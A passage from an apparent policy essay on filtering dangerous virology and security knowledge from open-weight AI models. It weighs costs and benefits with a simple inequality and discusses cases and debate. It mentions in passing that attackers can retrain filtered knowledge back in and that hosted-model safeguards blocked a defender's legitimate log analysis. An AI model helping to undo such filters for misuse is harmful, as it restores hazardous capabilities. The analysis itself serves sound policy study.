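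Legitimate users and misusers may well switch models at different rates. A hospital that has spent months checking one model cannot quickly move to another, and its rules may forbid the alternative altogether, whereas a criminal needs no institutional approval. On the other hand, a virologist would find it easier than a misuser to get access to a hosted service that checks credentials.

Price can make a hosted model less useful as a replacement for a filtered open model. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A poorly funded laboratory that chose an open model for its price would be worse off if filtering removed useful knowledge, even if a better hosted model offered that knowledge.

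Cheap retraining reduces both the loss from filtering an open model and the protection it gives. A laboratory with its own virology papers can cheaply train the knowledge back in, which lowers *C*, but an attacker can do the same, which lowers *e*. If both fall by the same proportion, the decision about whether to filter stays the same. For example, if both fall by half, the filter in the table's second row prevents 20 units of harm for a loss of 5, so it is still worthwhile. The filter in the last row prevents only 4 units for the same loss, so it still isn't worthwhile.

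If retraining is easier for legitimate users than for attackers, it strengthens the case for filtering. This may be true when the users are virologists and the attackers are novices. But a hospital or small company that wants to use the model may have no one who can fine-tune it. If anyone posts a restored version online, both *e* and *C* move towards zero, because everyone can then download a model that has the missing knowledge.

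Most users of a hosted model cannot retrain it, so they lose all the filtered knowledge unless the host restores it. This further weakens the case for filtering a hosted model, where the benefit is already small.

### Open models as a fallback for defenders

Safeguards on hosted models can hinder legitimate security work, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion, and its staff then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attackers had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code.

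The staff ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines instead and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and access keys it contained, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

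The episode matters for filtering because the open model made up for errors in the hosted models' safeguards. If publishers removed all security knowledge from open models, the next company in this position might have no model that could help. *C* would then include a failure when a defender had the least time to find an alternative, and an average over ordinary days would understate the effect of that failure.

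However, GLM-5.2, the model that helped, was not especially good at attacks. It scored only 24% on ExploitBench and completed none of its attacks. A model evidently doesn't need to be able to build a complete exploit to read a log of someone else's attack. A filter that removed some of the exploit-building ability but preserved the log-reading ability might do defenders little harm. But cyber skills are hard to separate, and we can't tell from one incident what defenders will need in others.

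Users can also lose access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to their requests. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that filters its open model and directs specialists to a hosted version exposes them to this kind of risk.

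### The July 2026 letter

Companies that favour open weights make a broader version of the defenders' argument in a letter of 24 July 2026, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly offer hosted models. Anthropic did not sign.

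The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that relying on a few hosted models creates single points of failure, which can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. With open models, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. In the inequality, these claims would make *H* lower than it seems, because open models also prevent some harm, and would make the *C* of restrictions large.

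The letter's signatories argue against prohibiting open weights, which is a much stronger measure than filtering. A publisher can filter a model's training data and still release the weights. EleutherAI signed the letter and took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, so an organization can evidently support open release while developing filters. The defensive argument does apply to filtering when a filter removes information that defenders need.

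Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in an Anthropic post. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried that nobody can withdraw released weights, and that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

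People disagree about computer security in the same way. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls that overstated. He says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because a patch can protect every organisation that installs it, but slow organisations remain exposed until they do.

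Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that depend on open ones. Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or hosted, would at least replace some of both sides' assumptions with measurements. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because it would also be at risk.

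To inform decisions about filtering, such tests would need to include filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, both after hostile retraining and with access to search, as well as the best open models already available. Results from the unfiltered version would help estimate *H*, the difference between the two versions would help estimate *e*, and results from the existing models would help estimate *s*. Estimating *C* would require defenders and vaccine researchers to try both versions in their own work.

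Even for the same open model, filtering could be worthwhile for one subject and not for another. Security teams often use an attacker's methods to find a weakness and can sometimes repair it within days, so removing those methods directly hinders defence. Doctors don't need to know how to make a virus more transmissible in order to treat patients. Vaccine researchers may need some of that knowledge, but there are far fewer of them, and a vetted hosted service could meet many of their needs. A publisher could therefore have good reason to filter hazardous virology strictly while leaving most security knowledge in.
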